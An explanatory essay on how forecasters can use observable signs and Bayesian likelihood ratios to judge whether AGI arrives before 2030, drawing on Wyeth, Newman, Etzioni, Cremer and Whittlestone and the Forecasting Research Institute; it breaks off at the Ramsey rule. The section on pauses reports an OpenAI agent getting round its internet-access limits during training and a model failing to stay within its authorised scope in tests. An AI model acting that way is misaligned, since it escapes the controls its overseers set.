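# Signs that would tell a world with AGI before 2030 from one without

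## The question and the signs people proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do essentially any intellectual task a human can. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and some expect it before 2030. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century.

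Both camps look at the same AI systems, so one way to make progress is to ask what each expects to see in the meantime. In spring 2025, a reader asked Cole Wyeth, who doubted the early dates, "What would you expect the world to look like if AGI < 2030?" Wyeth replied with six signs. The exchange took place under his post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate over AI forecasting. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A few months earlier, Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, had published a longer list with dates attached.

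A forecaster using such lists compares the early hypothesis, that AGI arrives by 31 December 2029, with the late hypothesis, that it does not. As of October 2026, about three years remain before that date. A sign is an observable development that someone offers as evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Its worth depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

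### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all the proposed signs concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers and trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each guess. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet very useful. Further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. People rate its answers, and the developer reinforces the kind they prefer. The developer can also give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the working that leads to correct answers. OpenAI used this second method to train o1 and o3, which it announced in late 2024. People call them reasoning models because they write out long stretches of working before they answer.

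An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The software around the model gives it a goal, runs whatever command the model writes, feeds the result back as new text, and repeats. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so an agent needs to be more reliable than a model that gives a single answer in a chat.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems with each other and across years. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with clear right answers because these are the easiest to mark, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over how well success on such tasks predicts success at the rest of human work.

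### Wyeth's six signs

The graph that provoked Wyeth's post plots the time horizon of AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best system at the time had a 50% time horizon of roughly an hour, and that length was doubling every seven months. METR (2026) has since warned that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently.

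METR's paper noted that a naive extension of the trend would have AI completing tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. Many readers took this as support for AGI before 2030. Wyeth inferred a later date from the same trend. In his view, AGI has to be able to invent important new ideas, and he thought this takes a person at least a month and possibly as long as a doctoral thesis. He therefore read the trend as placing AGI between mid-2030 and 2040, which was close to his existing median. He also saw no principled reason for the trend to hold.

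When the reader asked what an early-AGI world would look like, and what evidence would convince him that he was in one, he objected that these are two questions. AGI might well arrive before 2030 without anyone being able to tell in advance, since nobody has a good enough theory of how these networks learn. He also thought that a world on course for early AGI would mostly look like the actual world of 2025, in which AI could already pass for human in conversation and handle some programming. What interested him was the departures:

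- There would perhaps be a few novel insights or discoveries from language models, in domains where they have an advantage over people.
- Hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, would be easier to get rid of.
- Self-driving vehicles would maybe be more common and more robust.
- AI would be a little more useful (he expected this only weakly) and would have grown steadily more useful over the previous couple of years (he expected this more strongly, and had not found it so).
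- Claude, the language model made by the company Anthropic, would probably be better at playing the video game Pokémon.
- The METR graph would look different. He did not think that task length should be the bottleneck, and took the fact that it was as an indication that something in the approach does not scale. He added that he was not sure.

Each item could shift his opinion to some degree, he wrote, but mainly it would be novel insights. That fits what he had argued before. In an earlier post he had called it a crucial test that language models had never done anything important, and Abram Demski, another LessWrong writer, had answered by asking the forum for counterexamples. The other thing that would change Wyeth's mind was METR's results holding up. This is a slightly odd pair with the last item on his list, because a trend can hold up for years without the graph taking on the different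 look that he had in mind. (In 2026 he added a note at the top of the post saying that it looked as if he had been wrong.)

It was a quick reply in a comment thread, and it doesn't specify the number of insights, the size of the driverless fleet, an error rate or any dates. One reader raised this problem with the Pokémon sign, asking what rate of progress Wyeth would expect if AGI were close, and whether it would matter if an agent finished the game in six months, a year or two years. Similar questions could be asked about the other five signs.

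### Newman's two scenarios

Newman (2025) supplied dates in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, an essay published on 6 January 2025 and posted on LessWrong, lightly edited, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He wrote down the slowest path to AGI that he could argue for, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses, then the fastest one he could seriously describe, and looked for points where an observer could tell them apart.

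In the slow scenario, making models larger yields diminishing returns, because good training data runs short and the cost becomes hard to justify. Reasoning models keep setting benchmark records, but the gains stay within what Newman calls neatly encapsulated tasks, which can be stated in full and marked right or wrong. People learn to separate such tasks from their work and hand them to AI, but the rest of the work limits the overall speed-up, an effect engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a person ten times faster at half of a job, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster, and even a thousandfold speed-up of that half makes the whole job slightly less than twice as fast. Agents disappoint because they fail to find the information they need, revise their plans badly and fall for scams. Further progress depends on breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, which come once every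 few years. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world as a whole is not drastically different.

In the fast scenario, AI speeds up AI research. Machine-generated text and problems turn out to be good training material, so more computing power can make up for scarce data. AI tools make researchers more productive, the resulting methods lead to better tools, and eventually most of the innovation comes from AI. For a while, AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but still poor at things like setting a research agenda. Even so, laboratories can run so many experiments that they stumble on ways forward. Newman thought this path would also need some particular breakthroughs. Models would have to keep and revise notes as they work, continue learning from experience, as a salesman improves over 500 pitches, and handle messy problems that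 can't be separated from their context. He admitted he had no clear idea how the last of these might happen quickly.

He based his estimate of the earliest date on the pace of past breakthroughs. The step from GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, to o3 took roughly two years and involved, by his count, one major breakthrough. He thought AGI needed several more, so it should take at least twice as long after o3. He found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 unless the field got lucky with breakthroughs, small improvements in training happened to produce large gains in ability, and algorithms became efficient so fast that a limited supply of chips did not matter.

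These are the indicators that he thought the public would be able to see on a fast path:

- Progress in reasoning is real and sustained, and spreads from mathematics and code to tasks without clear right and wrong answers.
- AI copes with work that does not fit in a tidy chat session. His example is drafting a marketing campaign, which means digging through a company's files for the product, the audience and the results of past campaigns.
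- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People widely adopt agents that pursue goals in open environments, over stretches that grow to several hours and look likely to reach months.
- Users actually hand over longer and longer tasks, and find the wait and the cost worthwhile.
- Adoption moves beyond enthusiasts, because AI adapts itself to the job as a new employee would.
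- At least one larger model brings a broad advance on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- Unexpected breakthroughs arrive at a rate of at least one a year, each comparable to the first reasoning models.

Newman wrote that if AGI was coming within a few years, there should be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent. He made an exception for regulation and entrenched interests, which could hold back adoption without holding back AI development. He treated plain inertia differently, since people may be slow to adopt a tool because it is still not very flexible.

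Most of the list depends on the distinction between encapsulated and messy work, which remains relevant. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Newman left out the indicator he thought was probably the most important, which was how much AI is speeding up AI research. He doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. A commenter challenged him with a scenario in which, by January 2027, AI could do the vast majority of a research engineer's job and made a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter gave this about a 20% chance and suspected that it would hardly change Newman's mind, because his indicators put so much weight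 on breakthroughs. Another commenter thought that nothing short of AGI could produce a tenfold speedup. This commenter believed AI research is limited by computing power and by senior researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, so cheap, fast engineering might double the pace at most. Someone who agrees with the first commenter will watch engineers' work inside AI companies, while someone who agrees with the second will watch for original ideas.

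Newman's fast and slow scenarios are the two ends of a range and don't correspond to the early and late hypotheses. He estimates that even the fast scenario reaches AGI no sooner than about the start of 2029, one year before the early hypothesis's deadline. Every indicator on his list could appear on schedule and AGI could still arrive in 2031.

### What counts as AGI

Wyeth and Newman were also forecasting different events. For Wyeth, AGI should be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and a system that could do everything except have important new ideas would not qualify. Newman's AGI is a system that could take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. Unlike Wyeth's definition, Newman's has a cost requirement and includes physical work, and a system could meet it while leaving almost 5% of economic activity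 to people.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gave its panel a different definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same publication describes the system as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sounds even harder. Strictly, the panel forecast the year in which most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

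None of these is a stricter version of another. A system could meet the institute's standard without inventing an important idea, if invention falls in the tenth of a scientist's tasks that the definition leaves out. A system that met Wyeth's standard could fail the institute's by costing too much to run.

In a hypothetical case, a language model working alone proves a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for years. The computing costs $3 million, whereas a human expert would have needed two years and $300,000. Wyeth would consider this strong evidence, because original insight was the ability he thought AI lacked and the thing most likely to change his mind. It would count for much less on Newman's definition, because a theorem is about as neatly encapsulated as a task can be and mathematical research is a tiny part of economic activity. His slow scenario also already has AI continuing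 to improve at hard mathematics. On the institute's definition, the result concerns one part of one occupation and exceeds the cost limit at ten times the human cost, though a forecaster might reasonably expect the price to fall.

Other definitions shift the date in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the one on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, a LessWrong post called *AGI is Here* said that AGI had arrived. Its test was what the writer would probably have required of AGI in 2018, such as being able to think, plan and achieve goals.

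## What makes a sign informative

Whichever definition of AGI a forecaster chooses, the arithmetic for learning from a sign is the same. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation:

P(early | sign) = P(early) × P(sign | early) / P(sign)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(sign | early) is the probability that the sign appears if AGI arrives by the end of 2029. For the late hypothesis the rule reads:

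P(late | sign) = P(late) × P(sign | late) / P(sign)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(sign) and leaves:

P(early | sign) / P(late | sign) = (P(early) / P(late)) × (P(sign | early) / P(sign | late))

The odds of AGI arriving before 2030, after seeing a sign, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 3 triples them, which raises a probability of 50% to 75% but a probability of 1% only to about 3%.

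The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, considered the subject almost as important as probability itself. Alan Turing measured the weight in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm). Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses bits, so each likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. A ratio of 3 to 1 is about 4.8 decibans or 1.6 bits, whatever the starting forecast. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can add up the weights of several signs if the signs are independent under each hypothesis, though signs of AI progress rarely are.

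### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives the early hypothesis a 20% chance. She thinks a certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing by some date if the early hypothesis is true, and a 20% chance if the late one is. These numbers are made up. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the sign raises her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the date passes without the sign, her odds halve to 1:8, or about 11%, because the chance of not seeing it is 40% under the early hypothesis and 80% under the late one.

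The same calculation can be done with a hundred imagined worlds. AGI arrives by the deadline in 20 of them. The sign appears in 12 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80. So AGI arrives by the deadline in 12 of the 28 worlds with the sign (43%) and in 8 of the 72 without it (11%).

Before she looks, she has a 28% chance of moving up to 43% and a 72% chance of moving down to 11%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, which is where she started. This always happens, because sorting the 20 early worlds by whether they contain the sign doesn't change how many there are. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the rule its popular name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians knew the result long before that, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

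Nobody can therefore reasonably expect the next year's news to make them more confident of early AGI. Anyone who does expect this should already have a higher forecast. If a sign's appearance would raise the forecast, its absence must lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials described by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused women. If a woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. A forecaster makes the same mistake if they count a benchmark record as evidence for early AGI but would have blamed a failure on a badly designed test.

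The example also shows that a single sign moves a forecast only a little toward the truth. On average, the forecaster should end up at about 30% if AGI is coming by the deadline, and at about 17% if it isn't.

### Impressive signs and expected signs

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result now is under each of two hypotheses. People tend to judge a result instead by how far it exceeds what they used to think AI could do, but a result that is astonishing by the standards of 2020 can be almost certain under both hypotheses. More records in self-contained mathematics are an example for anyone who accepts Newman's two scenarios, since both include them.

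The table compares the sign from the worked example with two other invented ones, again starting from 20%.

| Invented sign | Chance if early | Chance if late | Likelihood ratio if it appears | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| Expected either way | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |
| Rare | 6% | 2% | 3 | 43% | 19% |

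Seeing the sign that everyone expects changes the forecaster's estimate by less than one percentage point. Its absence would change the estimate far more, but she has only a 9% chance of finding it absent. The rare sign has the same likelihood ratio as the one in the worked example, but she will probably never see it, and not seeing it hardly changes her estimate. LessWrong's reference page on conservation of expected evidence gives the general principle that a large chance of weak evidence in one direction balances a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

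The late hypothesis covers AGI in 2031, AGI in 2080 and no AGI at all, so the chance of seeing a sign under it is an average over all of these. The 20% in the worked example could come from a forecaster who puts 20 of her 80 late percentage points on 2030–34, where she gives the sign a 50% chance of appearing, and the other 60 on later dates or never, where she gives it 10%. Another forecaster might agree with all of those conditional chances and also start at 20% for the early hypothesis, but put 50 of his 80 late points on 2030–34. His chance of seeing the sign under the late hypothesis is then 35%, so seeing it raises his probability of the early hypothesis to only 30%, while hers rises to 43%, though neither has made a mistake. Most signs of progress would appear in much the same way whether AGI was coming in 2029 or 2032, so they favour "soon" over "much later" more strongly than they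 favour "before 2030" over "after".

### Lead time, visibility, gaming and fixed criteria

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four "canaries" for human-level AI, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. He would take notice when AI could do any of the following:

- formulate its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when she decides to work on parallel parking
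- drive at a human level
- do a doctor's whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues, when so far it could only read scans
- hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could not

He left out the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a machine from a human in conversation, because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He also left out victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem.

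Etzioni believed that once a canary died there would be ample time to build safeguards. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, mostly agreed that AGI would be close by then, but objected that there would therefore not be ample time. If only a system on the verge of AGI could produce a sign, the sign has a high likelihood ratio but arrives too late to be much use, and its absence today is weak evidence against AGI before 2030. An easier sign gives more warning but separates the hypotheses less well. Etzioni's conversation canary turned out to be easy. By 2025 Wyeth took it for granted that AI could pass for human in conversation, and he still doubted the early dates for AGI.

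A sign must also be publicly observable and hard to fake, and someone must have said beforehand what would count. An imaginary benchmark on which the best system scores 5% at launch and 95% eight months later can illustrate these requirements.

A benchmark that saturates in eight months gives a forecaster little lead time. It provides a handful of readings, and after that it can't measure further improvement. A system two years short of AGI and one twenty years short might both score 95%, because the benchmark has no harder tasks to separate them.

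The benchmark is the more visible sign because anyone can read the score, whereas few people can see how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders may still not know how much computing power the system used, how many attempts it made, or whether its training included very similar problems.

Gaming is a more serious problem because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Commenters on the reply to Etzioni discussed this for Winograd schemas, sentences such as "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large", where readers need some knowledge of the world to tell what "it" refers to. Etzioni had used one to show how little Alexa understood. One commenter noted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had already raised the best score on such sentences from 63% to 71%, while people score about 92%. Another replied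 that human-level accuracy on the schemas would be much less impressive than passing a Turing test run by an expert who knew the usual tricks, because their rigid format and small range of problems made them easier to game.

Gaming makes a test score less informative because companies have just as much reason to chase a high score if AGI is decades away. Suppose that in half of the worlds where the sign from the worked example would not have appeared, some developer trains specifically for the test and gets the score anyway. The chance of seeing the sign then rises from 60% to 80% under the early hypothesis and from 20% to 60% under the late one. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, so seeing the sign raises the forecast from 20% to 25% instead of 43%.

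Benchmarks give numerical scores, so a forecaster can write down in advance which score by which date would change her mind. People often don't do this when scores rise this fast. Afterwards, one person can call the year's fastest-rising benchmark a sign, though with enough benchmarks, one would probably have risen sharply whether or not AGI was coming before 2030. Another can decide that the test was too easy. Yudkowsky gives this kind of after-the-fact interpretation as the reason scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

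### Canaries from maps of dependencies

Etzioni drew up his list from his own judgement. Later in 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone borrowed his term "canaries" in *Canaries in Technology Mines* and proposed a procedure for finding them. Researchers first ask experts which milestones lie between current AI and some target. The experts then draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would make progress on B more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, since a breakthrough there should lead to several others. Cremer and Whittlestone cite as a precedent the training method behind modern neural networks, which arguably prepared the way for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

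They tried part of this out with high-level machine intelligence as the target, defined as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 from machine learning or other AI-related computer science and the rest from fields such as philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and mathematics. Few people know much about the route to human-level AI, so the interviewers asked about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. For example, they asked what deep learning would never be able to do. They turned the answers into 34 milestones, including common sense, causal reasoning and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight).

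The researchers identified two candidates from the map. One was symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into abstract, separate parts and recombine them, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and revise it. They thought this would enable continual learning and work in settings where rewards come long after the actions that earned them. In *Artificial Canaries*, a reprint of a 2021 article, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) added a third candidate, the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They also counted a milestone as a canary if it was a bottleneck, meaning that some important later step could not be reached without it.

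Flexible memory has held up rather well. Five years later, Newman independently listed note-keeping and continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI would need. But the map has little authority. Experts supplied the milestones, while Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves and presented the result as one of many possible maps. They also left building tests to later work. Some of the milestones may be the same thing under two names. Language models have since become fluent in grammar and strong at mathematics, both of which the map placed downstream of symbol-like representations, but there is still no agreed way to tell whether the models have such representations.

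For a forecaster, the larger problem is that a map of dependencies contains no likelihood ratios. An arrow from flexible memory to continual learning doesn't help anyone judge how likely flexible memory is by 2028 if AGI is thirty years away. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to give governments and the public time to prepare, so they favoured a low threshold for calling something a canary, reasoning that monitoring a few false alarms does less harm than missing a real one. That is sensible for a government, but a false alarm is a sign that appears under the late hypothesis, so a list with a low threshold will contain many signs with ratios close to 1. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledged that their approach assumes a delay between the canary and what follows, and that progress might sometimes be too fast for one.

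### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's method scores signs numerically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks events by how much they would change people's estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The scoring method can also be used for AGI dates, but the rankings can't, because they are about extinction.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI and existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at short-range forecasting. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction and then named events, usually at successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would raise the estimate a lot. The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions, most with detailed rules for settling the answer. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters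 and eleven experts carefully rated a shortlist.

A rater gives the probability that the answer to a question will be yes, and the probability of extinction if it is. (The probability of extinction if the answer is no then follows from conservation of expected evidence.) The score measures how far each answer would move the forecast, weights the two movements by their chances, and adds them up:

value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

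For a forecast that moves from p to q, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions: q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Dividing the total by the value of learning the final outcome gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the sign is expected to remove. The sign in the worked example above would remove about 12%. Both kinds of weak sign score much lower, at 0.6% for the one everyone expects and 0.8% for the rare one.

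These are the four highest-scoring questions for each group, with one question in common:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of things like their money, voting or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
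| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay it too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

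The interviews produced better questions than the ones people were already forecasting. Nine of the thirteen new questions that superforecasters rated in full scored higher than all ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Popular questions about language models playing chess and AI making films scored 0.00%.

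Even so, the experts' average scores were low in absolute terms, at 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect little from any sign visible before 2030, even one that experts designed to be informative. The outcome in question was more than seventy years away, and signs of something closer could be much more informative.

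The ranking is fragile because no difference between any two questions within a group was statistically significant, and averages sometimes reflected one person's view. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance to AI shutting people out of money, voting or the internet, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty. The others thought the event much more likely, and on average it would not have changed their estimates. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who took part in both raised their baseline estimates of extinction about fourfold, a bigger change than most of the signs were expected to cause.

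Several people also struggled with the task and at first gave numbers implying that the sign and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. The experts had all started out worried about AI and the superforecasters sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise and prior opinion. The interviews, question-writing and surveys also took a lot of work.

McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. Until then, anyone can use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series to forecast four of the most informative questions and how each answer would change the chance of extinction.

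## What a missing sign shows

When Wyeth put novel insights on his list of signs, he added that he wasn't convinced there had been any, and that "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This follows from conservation of expected evidence, but how far the lack of discoveries should lower his forecast depends on premises that he left unstated in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*:

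1. If AGI were going to arrive before 2030, language models would probably have made a few discoveries by now.
2. If they had made any, people who follow the field would probably know.
3. Nobody knows of any.

People can know of a discovery by a language model only if a model has made one and people have noticed it, so the chances of the two multiply. Suppose language models would have made a discovery by now in 60% of the worlds where AGI arrives before 2030, and people would have noticed it in half of those cases. Then people would know of a discovery in only 30% of the worlds where AGI arrives before 2030, so knowing of none would not be surprising even if AGI will arrive by then.

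People disputed the third premise even in spring 2025. When Demski asked for counterexamples, forum members offered several, then argued about whether each idea was new and whether the model or the people around it deserved the credit. One of them complained that any example can be argued against. Without agreed criteria, the claim that "nobody knows of any" depends partly on a judgement about what counts as an example.

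### Signs that appear late

A commenter on Wyeth's post rejected the first premise. The commenter wrote that very few people ever produce a truly novel insight at the frontier of knowledge, and that Wyeth was therefore asking AI to match the top 0.1% of human ability in an active research field. The commenter did not expect this until AGI was extremely close. If that is right, the lack of discoveries in 2025 was to be expected under both hypotheses.

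The commenter assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI, which has often been false. Wyeth had expected discoveries only in domains where language models have an advantage over people, one being how much they have read. Long before it could run a research project, a model might connect two results that no single chemist knows. In his earlier post, Wyeth had found it telling that models had memorized so much yet made no such connections. The sign should therefore come early on his view, rather than late as the commenter's view implies.

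Their disagreement is about lead time, which is how long before AGI a sign appears. A small model shows how much depends on it. All the inputs are assumptions:

- It is December 2026, and the forecaster gives the early hypothesis a 20% chance before considering the sign.
- If AGI arrives by the deadline, it is equally likely to do so at any point in the next 36 months.
- The sign's lead time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 36 months, whatever the date of AGI.
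- Under the late hypothesis, the sign is missing with probability 0.95. AGI is then more than 36 months away, so the sign could be present only as a false alarm.

In an early world, the sign is still missing if AGI is further away than the sign's lead time. Both times come from the same range, so this happens half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the forecast from 20% to about 12%.

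Now suppose the lead time is at most 12 months. It averages 6 months, so the chance that the sign has already appeared is 6/36, and the chance that it is still missing is 0.83. The forecast falls only to about 18%. The table adds a sign that always comes exactly two years ahead, and shows how the forecast would change if each sign were present.

| Lead time (assumed) | Chance it is still missing, if early | Forecast if missing | Forecast if present |
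|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 24 months | 33% | 8% | 77% |
| 0 to 36 months | 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 0 to 12 months | 83% | 18% | 45% |

The last column depends heavily on the 5% chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 20%, seeing the sign with a lead time of up to 36 months would raise the forecast to 38% instead of 71%. Not seeing it would still lower the forecast to about 14%, so the figures for missing signs depend less on the false-alarm rate.

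These results depend on when the forecaster expects AGI. Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Someone who agrees with him thinks that if AGI arrives before 2030, it will arrive in 2029, at least 24 months from now. A sign with a lead time of up to 12 months would not have appeared yet even if AGI were coming in 2029, so its absence today would be no reason to lower the forecast. The absence of the sign with a lead time of up to 36 months would lower the forecast only to 18%.

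A short-lead sign becomes more useful near the deadline. If AGI has not arrived by December 2028, that alone lowers the original forecaster's 20% to about 8%, because AGI would already have arrived in two-thirds of the early worlds. In the remaining early worlds, the sign with a lead time of up to 12 months has a 50% chance of still being missing by then. If it is missing, her forecast falls further, to about 4%.

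### Signs that nobody notices

The same commenter also thought that if Gemini 2.5, then Google's newest model, could already make discoveries, people would not necessarily know. Few research laboratories had seriously tried to make discoveries with language models, and they had had little time to learn how to use the current ones.

Demski heard a second-hand story that shows how a discovery could go unrecorded. A chemist was stuck on one step of a synthesis and had searched the internet without success. The chemist then got a probable explanation and a suggested change from a language model, and the change worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it had come from the internet, until further searching turned up no trace of it. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the story. Even if the story is false, most users who get a working answer have no reason to check whether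 it is new, let alone publish it.

The lead-time model can also account for imperfect detection. Suppose outsiders would notice the sign 60% of the time if it existed. When the lead time is up to 36 months, not having seen the sign lowers the forecast from 20% to 15%, compared with 12% if detection were certain. When the lead time is up to 12 months, the forecast falls to 19% instead of 18%. Poor detection matters less for the late-appearing sign because that sign probably doesn't exist yet.

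Some signs are easier to detect than others, and the chance of detection changes over time. People can count driverless taxis on the street but not good ideas in private chats, and a new ability may go unnoticed for years if firms adopt AI slowly. A lack of reported discoveries is therefore weak evidence in the first weeks after a model's release, and stronger evidence after thousands of scientists have spent a year trying to get something new out of it. A forecaster who explains this lack by saying the discoveries are hidden should state in advance how much failed searching would change their mind, because otherwise no observation could count against their claim.

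Outsiders also can't test a company's unreleased models. The company may publish what such a model has done, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with a large batch of mathematical manuscripts. But it chooses what to publish and when, so outsiders can learn of a success without learning how often the model failed, or hear nothing at all.

### Pauses and withheld models

In 2026, leading developers deliberately paused some training and shelved a release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's riskier training environments. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader halt, covering training, evaluation and tool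 use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

A company that withholds a finished model hides what the model can do, but this need not delay AGI much, since the company can keep using the model and building its successor. Forecasters may therefore miss progress that has already happened, so a missing sign should count for less as evidence against AGI before 2030.

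A pause in training can explain why a sign is missing, but it shouldn't make a forecaster more confident of AGI by 2030, because it also delays AGI, possibly past the deadline. Suppose all developers had stopped training for six months during 2026, delaying both AGI and the sign by six months. In the model with a lead time of up to 36 months, one-sixth of the early worlds would become late ones, lowering the forecast from 20% to about 17% before the forecaster considers the sign. The sign's absence would then be weaker evidence, because it would be missing in 58% of the remaining early worlds instead of 50%. Together, these effects would leave the forecast at 11%, compared with 12% had there been no pause.

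The documented pauses were much smaller than this. A two-week delay for everyone would lower a 20% forecast by about 0.3 percentage points, and a pause at one company has less effect if its rivals carry on. The September halt is harder to assess because OpenAI tied its end to additional safeguards rather than a date.

A pause may also be evidence that AGI is near, because developers have more reason to stop when their models are powerful enough to do damage. But an agent can break out of a test environment and still be unable to do most human work, so the incidents behind these pauses could easily have happened even if AGI were many years away.

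### Interest rates as a missing sign

Wyeth's second argument from a missing sign was about interest rates. He wrote that they would be very high if AGI were arriving in 2030, and he believed they were not, though he admitted that he knew little about the subject. The argument comes from a January 2023 forum post by three economics researchers, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. Although each step is plausible and the data are public, the argument is hard to judge because high rates may be absent for reasons unrelated to AGI.

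A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, and real rates rise. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

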